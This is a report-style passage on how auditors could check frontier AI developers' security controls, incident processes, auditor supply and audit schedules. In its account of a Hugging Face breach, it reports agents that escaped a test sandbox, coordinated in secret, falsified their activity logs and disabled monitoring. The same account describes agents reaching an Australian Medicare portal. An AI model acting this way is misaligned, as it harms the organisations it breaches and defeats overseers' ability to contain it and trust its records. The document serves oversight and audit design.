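The developer overlay matters most for frontier audits. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes it as a mapping from the general catalogue to two documents, one on secure software development for AI models and the other a draft on managing misuse. According to the page, the mapping depends on available resources.

Auditors have no finished NIST overlay to apply to a frontier developer. As of October 20, 2026, the newest draft on NIST's project page was *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), a January outline for predictive AI, such as software that screens job applications. It is a discussion draft whose content will go into two later NIST reports. The SL5 draft uses the same catalogue and format, so auditors have a preliminary overlay for the highest level of security, but none from NIST for the levels that developers could reach sooner.

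### Eight baseline criteria

The criteria below draw on measures from RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, and Thiergart and colleagues, but the wording, tests and numbers are illustrative. Methods for testing accounts, logs and suppliers come from ordinary computer security and should carry over well. Auditors have much less experience testing AI agents' permissions.

| Criterion | Evidence | Type of test |
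|---|---|---|
| **1. Inventory.** The developer lists every system that holds or can reach weights, unreleased methods, training runs or test environments, and names an owner for each. | The list, cloud bills and network scans | Operating: the auditor starts from the bills and scans and looks for systems missing from the list. |
| **2. Logs.** The developer keeps access and transfer logs for 12 months, and administrators of a system cannot alter its logs. | Log settings and stored logs | Design and operating: the auditor performs 20 known actions, then looks for all 20 in the logs. |
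| **3. Access to weights.** Only approved people can use unreleased weights, through software that prevents copying. They lose access within 24 hours of leaving or changing jobs. | Permission lists and staff records | Operating: the auditor checks every departure and job change in the year. Adversarial: testers try to copy a dummy file. |
| **4. Test environments.** A test environment can reach only the outside addresses that staff approved for that test. | Network rules and traffic records | Adversarial: from inside, testers try to contact an outside server by every route they can find. |
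| **5. Agent permissions.** Each AI agent has its own account, with only the permissions its task needs, and the account closes when the task ends. No agent can change its own permissions or monitoring. | Agent accounts, permission records and activity logs | Operating: the auditor samples 60 agent tasks. Adversarial: testers instruct an agent to attempt forbidden actions. |
| **6. Training systems.** A second person approves every change to training code or data before a run uses it. | Change history and records of runs | Operating: the auditor traces 60 changes. Adversarial: testers try to slip in a harmless marked change. |
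| **7. Unreleased methods.** Only the teams that need a restricted document can read it, directly or through an AI assistant. | Document labels and permission lists | Adversarial: a tester with another team's account asks the internal assistant for a planted document. |
| **8. Suppliers.** The developer lists every supplier whose software, equipment or staff can reach the systems in the inventory, and reviews new software versions before it installs them. | Contracts, software lists and review records | Design and operating: the auditor picks 30 software packages from machines that load weights and traces each to a review. |

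The third criterion sets no limit on how many people may use the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people, while others thought a group that small was unnecessary or impractical. Software that lets researchers use a model without copying it eases that conflict, and testers can check whether the software works.

Two of the tests need particular care. When testers push an agent to attempt forbidden actions, the target should be a dummy system, because the agent might do real damage if the control fails. Testers should also remove the marked change from the training code before a real run begins.

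### Which tests come first

The inventory and logs come first because the other tests depend on them. Auditors should order the remaining tests by how many other safeguards a single failure would defeat, so the criteria covering weight theft, test environments and agent permissions should come next. The theft of a model's weights defeats usage monitoring, content filters and account bans, and the developer cannot get the weights back. A gap in a test environment lets a model with reduced safeguards reach outsiders. An agent that can change its own permissions could get around most of the other restrictions on it.

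The software part of the supplier criterion belongs with them, because a malicious package on a machine that loads weights is already inside most of the protections. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered attacks through AI developers' software suppliers feasible for attackers at every level of capability, but thought tampering with hardware was much harder for the less capable ones.

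Every year, auditors should therefore test the inventory, logs, access to weights, test environments, agent permissions and the software on machines that load weights. They should test training systems before the next large training run, even if no audit is due, because a developer that discovers tampering afterwards may have to train the model again.

Auditors can rotate the deeper tests of unreleased methods and other suppliers, with a design test in the years between. Methods come this late because their theft does not disable the safeguards on existing models, though this placement is debatable because a method can be worth more to a rival than any single model. If a method would make it much cheaper to build a dangerous model, auditors should test its protection every year too.

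Within each test, the auditor should look for ordinary mistakes before paying for an elaborate attack. The same experts judged that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords and wrong settings. Searching the company's code for passwords might take an afternoon, and could save the developer from paying an expensive team of attackers to find them.

Auditors need to check some controls years before they are due to be in operation. Isolated buildings and specialised chips take a long time to plan and build, so a developer that promises SL4 for 2029 should have contracts and a budget well before then. An auditor in 2028 can check whether the developer has started, even though there is no finished system to test.

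### How auditors can avoid becoming a leak

A firm that audits five developers and stores the results on its own network might hold a list of weaknesses at all five, which would make it a better target for thieves than any one developer. RAND lists vendors with access to information as one route to stealing model weights, and an auditor is such a vendor.

Auditors can do much of this work with less secret information than developers may fear. To test weight storage, they need permission settings, logs and a dummy file, but not a copy of the real weights. To test the protection of unreleased methods, they can plant their own document instead of opening the real ones.

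When auditors do need sensitive records, they can read them at the company on a monitored company computer. Brundage and colleagues compare this to the "clean rooms" used during mergers, where a small group studies confidential files under tight restrictions. Auditors can also limit what they write down. A note that "two of 60 accounts were closed late" is enough to support a finding, and it would help an attacker much less than the names of the accounts and servers.

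Restricted notes make it harder for a later reviewer to check the work, and they may conflict with California's 10-year record-keeping rule. The developer could keep the detailed papers in locked storage while the auditor keeps a cryptographic hash of each file. A reviewer could then use the hashes to detect changes made since the audit, but the hashes would not stop the developer from destroying the papers. It is unclear whether California would accept this.

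Splitting the team limits how much any one auditor can reveal. One person might examine weight storage while another examines suppliers, with neither seeing the other's files. But serious attacks often combine small weaknesses, and a split team can miss the combination. Suppose one auditor learns that old backups sit on a forgotten server, and another learns that a contractor can log in to that server. Neither fact may seem urgent alone, but together they give the contractor a route to the weights. At least one trusted person has to see both findings, preferably without taking them off the premises.

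Technical methods may eventually let an evaluator test a model while both sides keep their material secret. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that does this, but only on small systems outside normal use. Even a mature version would not help an auditor inspect a building or interview an engineer.

A developer could also use security as an excuse to hide a problem. If it refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors already do. The auditor should first offer a safer way to see the same evidence, such as watching an engineer run a query, because a developer that rejects every alternative has a much weaker case for secrecy.

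### Whether publication helps attackers

A published audit report could reveal unfixed weaknesses to attackers. If it disclosed that any researcher could read the old backups and that the repair was due in June, a thief would know how to get the data and how long they had to do it. A detailed audit schedule could also help attackers by showing them which controls nobody would test until the following year. An attack during a planned test might also go unnoticed if the security team mistook it for the auditors' work.

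This justifies keeping some details confidential, but not hiding the criteria. Capable attackers already know that developers should protect backups and remove old accounts, and RAND has published its whole list of attack methods. Keeping the criteria secret would hurt customers, officials and other auditors much more than it would hurt a foreign intelligence service.

| Information | Who should see it, and when |
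|---|---|
| Criteria and how often auditors test each group of controls | The public, before the audit |
| Exact dates and targets of adversarial tests | A few senior people at the developer |
| Technical details of a weakness | The staff who repair it and the board |
| The general nature of a serious weakness and how long it lasted | The public, after the repair |
| The number of serious findings, including unrepaired ones | The public, when the report appears |

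The last row gives readers some protection against excessive redaction. Illinois lets developers remove material to protect cybersecurity, so readers of a redacted report might otherwise be unable to tell whether the auditor found one minor fault or ten serious ones. A sentence such as "The auditor made four serious findings, and the developer has repaired three" would help a customer or official without showing a thief where the weaknesses are.

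Some risk would remain, because if reports showed that four developers had reached SL3 and a fifth had not, attackers would know which company to try first. Publishing the levels could put useful pressure on the fifth developer, but that developer might need a year or more to catch up. The auditor could give the board the full result immediately but wait a fixed period, say six months, before publishing the level. The delay should not be renewable, because a developer could otherwise keep a poor result secret by never fixing the problem.

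## Auditing incident processes

Even good security controls sometimes fail. The developer's incident process then determines how long the failure lasts, who hears about it and whether it happens again. The process has seven steps: detection, classification, escalation, containment, notification, investigation and correction. A developer can be good at every step and still mishandle many incidents. If each step works 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, only about 70 percent of incidents are handled correctly at all seven steps.

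### What counts as an incident

An auditor first has to know which events the developer should have recorded and reported. The table compares the legal definitions and deadlines. The California deadlines come from Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

| Rules | Events covered | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Theft of or tampering with weights that results in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 72 hours after the developer learns enough for a reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
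| California SB 53 | The same four kinds | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice (signatories only) | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches such as the theft of weights, even if nobody is hurt | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

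Under the definition that the Illinois General Assembly adopted, the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a thief copied the weights of a developer's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft until it hurt someone. The 24-hour rule does not change this, because it applies only to events that already meet the definition.

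An audit confined to statutory incidents would therefore miss nearly all near misses. A baseline should require developers to record every event in which a model, an employee or an intruder gets past a control, whether or not harm follows. An Illinois auditor could only recommend this unless the developer's framework already promised it. (It is also uncertain whether the Illinois audit covers the duty to report to the state at all.)

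Outsiders have few ways other than audits to check incident processes. California and Illinois both exempted incident reports from public records requests, and Illinois's yearly report will contain only anonymised totals.

### The breach that did not have to be reported

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, its agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI announced its part in it on July 21.

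A California emergency official told legislators in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, so most of the law's definition of a reportable incident did not apply. According to KQED, the law also excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

That exclusion may be narrower than it sounds. It is in the part of the definition about models that deceive their developer, and it covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, but Mission Local reports that the agents also left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception that the test was not meant to produce. The developer would still have to judge whether this showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The official's reading may well be right, but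 careful people could disagree, so an auditor should expect to find a written explanation for such a decision, dated before the deadline.

### What the auditor tests at each step

These criteria and their time limits are illustrative, like those for safety evaluations and security.

| Step | Criterion | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A person sees an alert within one hour after a model or user gets past a control. | Timed drills, and a search of the logs for events that nobody recorded |
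| Classification | Within 24 hours, trained staff rate the event's severity, compare it with each legal definition and record their reasons. | Two auditors rate past events without seeing the developer's ratings. |
| Escalation | Within two hours of a serious alert, it reaches someone who can stop the model. | The auditor calls the person on duty at a random hour, and checks past cases. |
| Containment | Staff can stop every copy of an agent and cancel its access within 30 minutes. | A timed drill with dummy agents |
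| Notification | The developer tells affected outsiders within 72 hours of a reasonable belief, and officials within the legal deadline. | The auditor works out from messages and logs when the developer knew enough. |
| Investigation | Someone who did not run the failed system establishes when the event began, what it affected and why controls missed it. | The auditor rebuilds the timeline of several cases from the original records. |
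| Correction | A case closes only after someone other than the repairer has tested the repair. | The auditor repeats the original failure on a dummy system. |

As with the security criteria, the methods are better established for human intruders than for AI agents, which may interfere with the monitoring.

In a timed drill, the auditor might start a harmless dummy agent that tries to reach a server the auditor controls. The auditor records when the alert appears, when a person opens it, when a manager hears about it and when the agent stops. At least one drill should take place at night or on a holiday, without the staff on duty knowing beforehand. A few successes prove little, because even a process that fails a quarter of the time will pass ten drills in a row about 6 percent of the time.

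The auditor also searches old logs for events that the developer never recorded. Comparing the findings with the incident log can give an estimate of how many events both missed, using capture-recapture, the method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose the incident log lists 40 events for one quarter, and the auditor finds 30, of which 20 are in the log. The log then seems to contain two-thirds of all events, which implies a total of about 60, including 10 that neither the developer nor the auditor found. This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. If an agent hides its tracks well, both searches are likely to miss the same events, and the true total is higher.

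Since agents have falsified their own logs, the auditor should search records that the agents could not have changed. These might include a network provider's traffic records, cloud bills and the inbox where other companies send complaints. Employee reports are another independent source. Illinois requires large developers to let staff who work on these risks anonymously report serious dangers and violations of the Act, and to provide monthly updates on the investigation. An auditor can compare the incident log with these reports once names and identifying details have been removed from them.

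Finally, the auditor follows a sample of cases from the first alert to closure. One case may matter far more than the others, and a random sample of 20 cases out of 80 would miss it three times out of four. The auditor should therefore examine every case the developer rated as serious and a random sample of the rest, because the developer may have rated some of them too low.

### Australia's Medicare portal

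OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI reportedly learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10.

The case would fail two steps of the baseline. Detection took one to three months, depending on the exact dates, and notification took another 10 to 40 days. An auditor should report the two delays separately because they need different remedies. Better monitoring would speed up detection, but it would not make a company notify others sooner once it knows about an incident.

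OpenAI might reply that in August it knew only that something unusual had happened, and needed time to work out whose data was involved. That could be a good answer, and the auditor would check it by finding the first message or log entry that identified the portal. Under the Illinois wording, the deadline runs from when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief, so time spent deciding how to classify the event does not extend it.

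The state deadlines probably would not have applied to this case anyway, because there is no sign that anyone was hurt. They also cover only reports to officials. The Illinois incident section does not require a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its model entered, although other laws or contracts might. That notice may be more urgent than the one to the state for a hospital or government that needs to protect its own data, so the baseline includes both.

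### What the outside investigators left out

OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face breach. Their report explained a lot about how the agents behaved, but it covered only 18 days, from June 26 to July 13. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and repaired the problem.

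An investigation with these limits can't replace an incident audit, because it leaves out most of what an auditor would test. The limits may have been sensible for a small team with little time, but an auditor should be able to choose the starting date based on the evidence. If the first warning came in May, the review should begin in May or earlier and establish who saw the warning and what they did next.

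OpenAI says it responded with stronger controls on agents, more isolated test environments and more resources for stopping misbehaviour quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). These are reasonable repairs, but to close the case, an auditor would still have to let a dummy agent try the same kind of escape and time how long the company took to notice.

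The outside assessments that OpenAI announced in November could supply some of the missing evidence. Apollo Research will receive records of flagged behaviour and of interventions, according to ITPro. An incident auditor needs the same records for all models, not only those in Apollo's study.

### California's allegations

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without proper oversight. The state is asking the court to order changes, impose penalties and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

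Several of the state's allegations, on which no court has ruled, concern the incident process. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the breach, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company itself reported these cases and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

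OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said that since the breach it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The large number of cases could mean that OpenAI's controls are poor, that it searches for cases more thoroughly than its competitors do, or both.

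An auditor should use the complaint as a list of things to check, not as evidence. To check the allegation about missed signs, the auditor should search the logs from before July. The 80 cases are few enough to review individually, so the auditor can count how many reached a senior manager, how many involved an outside organisation, and how many of those organisations heard about the incident. The lawsuit may make the audit harder, because a company that is being sued has reason to route incident records through its lawyers and claim they are confidential. The audit contract should therefore guarantee access to factual records, such as logs and timelines, even if legal advice about them stays private.

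### When an incident should reopen an earlier conclusion

Whether an incident means that an earlier audit was wrong depends on how surprising the incident would be if the audit's conclusion were true.

Suppose an auditor is 90 percent sure that a test environment works. A working environment lets an agent escape in 1 percent of years, and a broken one does in 50 percent. After one escape, the probability that the environment worked falls from 90 percent to about 15 percent (0.9 × 0.01, divided by 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5), so the auditor must withdraw the conclusion that it works. The result is different for a rule on approval forms if a well-run company has a late form in 60 percent of years and a badly run one has one every year. A single late form then lowers the auditor's confidence that the company is well run only from 90 to 84 percent, and that conclusion can stand until the next audit.

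A serious incident often undermines more than one conclusion. After the Hugging Face breach, an auditor would have to reopen any earlier finding that OpenAI's test environments were secure. The auditor would also have to recheck findings that relied on agents' activity logs, since agents had falsified some of those logs, and the scores from the hacking evaluation, since the agents were trying to get the answers. According to the Associated Press, the complaint says OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If so, an earlier finding of "no serious alerts" would be very weak evidence that no serious problems had occurred.

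An incident at one company sometimes means reopening audits at others. ITPro has traced incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations involving the same testing firm, Irregular. If several developers use the same supplier, a fault at one developer is a reason to check the others within days.

Waiting for the next annual audit is risky when evidence may disappear or the same failure could soon happen again. Reasonable triggers for an early audit would be:

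- an outsider discovers a serious incident before the developer does;
- anyone, including a model, tampers with logs or monitoring;
- a model or its weights leave the systems meant to contain them;
- a failure recurs after the developer has reported it fixed.

Illinois law sets no such triggers, so the contract or the framework would have to include them. The triggers also need a fairly high threshold. If OpenAI's 80 cases all fell within one year, an audit after each case would mean more than one audit a week.

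The auditor can come back in two stages. In the first day or two, someone makes sure that the developer keeps the relevant logs, and otherwise stays out of the way of the people containing the incident. The audit itself follows within, say, 30 days.

Early audits could also discourage developers from recording near misses. A smaller response to promptly reported incidents would help. A developer that reports an incident promptly might face a two-day check of the affected control, while one that hid the same incident would face a full audit of its incident process.

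### Whether to audit incident processes first

Testing incident processes takes relatively little auditor time. In the invented example used earlier to rank audits, checking the incident log took three auditor-weeks, while an attempt to steal a dummy file took 12. The results also improve the rest of the schedule, because auditors otherwise have to guess how likely each control is to fail. With a reliable record of near misses, they could base those estimates on past events. If 15 of a developer's 40 recorded events involved agents with too many permissions, the auditor would know to examine permission controls next.

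Incident processes help only after prevention has failed, which is sometimes too late. They help more when harm happens slowly. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so OpenAI could have prevented much of it by noticing within an hour. When harm builds up steadily, halving the time to containment does as much good as halving the number of incidents. But even perfect detection cannot undo the theft of model weights once a complete copy has left the developer's systems, so a developer with an excellent incident process and weak storage controls is still in serious danger.

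Incident records also provide little evidence about the worst events, which may never have happened. An audit schedule based on these records alone has the same weaknesses as any other schedule based on past failures.

The case for auditing the incident process first is therefore strong for a short check but weak for a complete audit. In the first two or three weeks, auditors could compare the incident log with independent records and run a few drills, while also checking the inventory and access logs. Tests of weight storage and test environments should not wait for the rest of the incident work. If the early check finds the incident log badly incomplete, those tests should happen sooner, because the developer might not notice a theft of weights or an escape from a test environment.

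## Auditor supply and a worked four-year schedule

Any audit schedule depends on the number of qualified auditors, and in late 2026 there were very few. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They were relatively little known until September, when Anthropic, OpenAI and the White House backed the use of independent evaluators.

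There seems to be no reliable count of qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public reports on total audit capacity at least every three months. California's register of auditors may not open until 2029. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI involves six people for four months, or about 100 auditor-weeks if they all work full time, and covers only a small part of what an annual audit would.

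### What audits cost, and who pays

Brundage and colleagues estimated the cost of an audit at each of their AI Assurance Levels, with "very high uncertainty". The totals in the last column are simple multiplication.

| Level | One developer | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1.5 million to $3 million |
| AAL-2 | About $1 million or more | $5 million or more |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | $15 million to $25 million a year, if "several" means three to five |

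Large developers can easily afford this. Automation may make audits cheaper, although auditors may then spend the savings on more computing power for harder tests.

How auditors should be paid is less clear. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluators and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model".

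### Independence rules shrink the pool

More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter states that frontier developers should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business, since it runs a joint business group with Anthropic. The letter also calls for each developer to embed several organisations with different expertise, so its conditions would increase demand for evaluators while disqualifying some of them.

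Limiting how much of an audit firm's income can come from one client would shrink the pool further. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of the firm's fees. A firm that audits only frontier developers would need at least seven equal clients to stay below 15 percent, and fewer than seven may be willing to hire it. In that case, the firm would need other kinds of work, or regulators would have to accept a higher limit.

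Evaluators funded by donations avoid this problem but depend on their donors instead. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people regard advanced AI as a grave danger. A developer that receives a bad report from such an evaluator might say the evaluator had made up its mind in advance.

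The risk of lawsuits also deters auditors. An auditor with a few dozen staff may refuse to examine the riskiest systems because a developer could sue over a report that hurt its share price. Brundage and colleagues suggest carefully limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. They also suggest training academics, including graduate students, to do part of the work, and using recent employees of AI companies as technical subcontractors but not as lead auditors. Security testers are easier to find because companies in every industry already hire them.

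Auditors also get less done if a developer's employees are afraid to talk to them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, two of whom said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI told CNBC that the three had broken its rules on sensitive company information, and it disputed a former employee's claim that staff were now afraid to speak to outsiders.

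### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to choose and pay auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had needed an annual audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence over inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

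The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half for a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
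- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of those plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. For fine particles from boilers, they reported 7 percent of readings above the limit, while the colleges reported 59 percent. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so the improvement came from the change in incentives, not from better firms joining the experiment.

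Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research network that tests policies with randomised trials, puts the reduction at 28 percent. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly. The size of the effect depends partly on a few old-system plants with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

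Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but no comparison group received the other three changes without it. The experiment was also too short to show whether auditors and the colleges would eventually collude.

Gujarat adopted random assignment and double-checking across the state in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. Software now picks the auditor, so neither auditors nor state officials can influence the choice. Plants pay a fixed price for the audit.

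### What AI regulators could copy

The experiment is a good reason not to follow Illinois in letting AI developers choose and pay their own auditors. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor may still soften a report to help win next year's contract.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a shared fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay the assessors. Each large developer might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. If an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million, even a $10 million contribution would pay for ten a year, so the fund could also train new auditors. Illinois developers could probably use such a fund without a change in the law by agreeing to hire whichever auditor it assigned.

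Assigning auditors at random would be harder than in Gujarat, where dozens of firms were available. If there were six AI audit firms and each had a disqualifying tie to two of five developers, each developer would have an average of 3.6 eligible firms. A new auditor would also need months to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about a client is expensive, and Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to move on after a set period. An assignment of about three years would satisfy both recommendations.

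Repeating one test in five would add about 20 percent to the auditors' workload, or about 5 percent if the second team repeated only a quarter of each selected test. The accuracy bonus is harder to copy. It makes sense for counting unapproved transfers in a log, where a second count can settle who was right. But when auditors judge whether a biology evaluation was hard enough, a bonus for matching the second team would reward them for guessing what that team will think.

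### A worked example with invented figures

All figures in this example are invented. Five developers, A to E, need audits of their safety evaluations, security controls and incident processes. Developers A and B are the riskiest. In each area, a design test takes 6 auditor-weeks, an operating test 10 and an adversarial test 16. The total is 32 auditor-weeks per area, 96 per developer and 480 for all five. Auditors can supply 100 auditor-weeks in the first year, 160 in the second, and 240 in each of the third and fourth.

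At an assumed $10,000 per auditor-week, a complete audit of one developer would cost $960,000, close to the AAL-2 estimate. Real audits may take much longer, since Apollo spent 100 weeks on a narrow assessment.

| Year | Weeks available | Breadth-first plan | Risk-first plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | All 15 design tests (90) | All security tests at A and B (64); incident-process design tests at all five (30) |
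| 2 | 160 | All 15 operating tests (150) | Security design and operating tests at C, D and E (48); safety-evaluation design tests at all five (30); incident-process operating tests at all five (50) and adversarial tests at A and B (32) |
| 3 | 240 | All 15 adversarial tests (240) | Security and incident-process adversarial tests at C, D and E (96); safety-evaluation operating and adversarial tests at all five (130) |
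| 4 | 240 | Half of a full repeat | Half of a full repeat |

Under either plan, auditors complete every test once by the end of year three. The plans differ mainly in what nobody has checked before then, and the difference is largest after year one:

| Area | Unchecked after year one, breadth-first | Unchecked after year one, risk-first |
|---|---|---|
| Security at A and B | Whether staff follow the controls; whether the controls withstand attack | Nothing |
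| Security at C, D and E | Whether staff follow the controls; whether the controls withstand attack | Everything |
| Safety evaluations at all five | Whether staff follow the procedures; whether independent testers can find what the evaluations missed | Everything |
| Incident processes at all five | Whether staff follow the procedures; whether they can handle a realistic drill | The same |

After a year of the breadth-first plan, an official could compare all five developers in every area, but only on the design of their controls. A thief might still be able to steal A's model weights. After a year of the risk-first plan, testers would have tried to steal weights from A and B, but no auditor would have looked at any safety evaluations. C, D and E could have almost no security without anyone outside knowing.

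The example treats auditor-weeks as interchangeable, but they are not. The risk-first plan needs 64 auditor-weeks of security work and no evaluation work in year one, so specialists in biology or model behaviour would have no tests to run that year. The breadth-first plan would employ them from the start, but it needs 80 auditor-weeks of adversarial tests of safety evaluations in year three, when there may not be enough people able to do them.

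### Keeping time for incidents and releases

In year one, the breadth-first plan leaves only 10 weeks, and the risk-first plan only six, for audits that a release, a material change or an incident might trigger. Such audits are also hard to predict from release dates because, as Apollo Research argues, some of the worst risks may arise during internal use.

Suppose the auditors hold back 20 percent of their time each year. Some tests then slip to the following year, when the auditors do them first:

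| Year | Weeks held back | What slips, breadth-first | What slips, risk-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 design tests | 3 incident-process design tests |
| 2 | 32 | 4 operating tests | 2 operating and 2 adversarial tests of incident processes |
| 3 | 48 | 6 adversarial tests | 6 adversarial tests |
| 4 | 48 | None, but only 96 weeks remain for repeats | None, but only 96 weeks remain for repeats |

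Either way, auditors now finish the first round of tests in year four. Some of that delay would have happened even without a reserve, because a serious incident would have pulled auditors away from planned work. With a reserve, they can decide in advance which tests to postpone.

If no event has triggered an audit by October, the auditors can spend the unused time on the postponed tests. In year one, 20 weeks would be enough to finish them all under either plan. But if each of the five developers had four triggering events, 20 weeks would allow only one week per event, so minor events should not trigger an audit.

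### Rotation from year four

Repeating every test would take 480 weeks, but auditors have only 240 in year four. The reserve takes 48 and the six postponed adversarial tests take 96, leaving 96 weeks. The auditors could use 90 of those to repeat all 15 design tests, so that every area at every developer gets at least a basic check that year. They would not repeat any operating tests until year five.

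If capacity then stays at 240 weeks, auditors can reserve 48 weeks each year, use 90 to repeat the design tests, and use the remaining 102 for operating and adversarial tests in rotation. A full set of operating and adversarial tests takes 390 weeks, so auditors would repeat each one about every four years. Without the reserve, they could finish the rotation in three years.

Some tests should not wait that long. If testers attack A's and B's security every year, they will use 32 of the 102 weeks, and the rest of the rotation will stretch to about five years. That is probably worthwhile if A and B hold the most dangerous models, but their competitors' operating tests would be up to five years old.

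### When each plan is better

A small model shows what the year-one choice depends on. In the model, a material failure is equally likely in each of the 15 combinations of developer and area, and developers fix every failure the auditors find. An ordinary failure causes 1 unit of loss, and a security failure at A or B causes *k* units. A design test finds a share *d* of failures, and all three tests together find 90 percent.

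The breadth-first plan runs a design test on all 15 combinations, so its value is proportional to *d*(13 + 2*k*). The risk-first plan runs all three tests on two costly combinations and a design test on five ordinary ones, so its value is proportional to 1.8*k* + 5*d*. The two are equal when

**k = 8d ÷ (1.8 − 2d)**

If design tests find 30 percent of failures, the risk-first plan is better whenever a security failure at A or B does more than twice as much harm as an ordinary failure. If they find half, the threshold rises to five times. Nobody has measured the share of failures that design tests find at AI developers, so an early pilot that ran all three tests on a few controls would help regulators choose a plan.

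In this model, the risk-first plan's score depends heavily on identifying the riskiest developers correctly. Suppose their security failures are four times as harmful as ordinary ones and design tests find 30 percent. The breadth-first plan then scores 6.3. The risk-first plan scores 8.7 if the regulator picks the right two developers, 6.0 if it gets one right and 3.3 if it gets neither.

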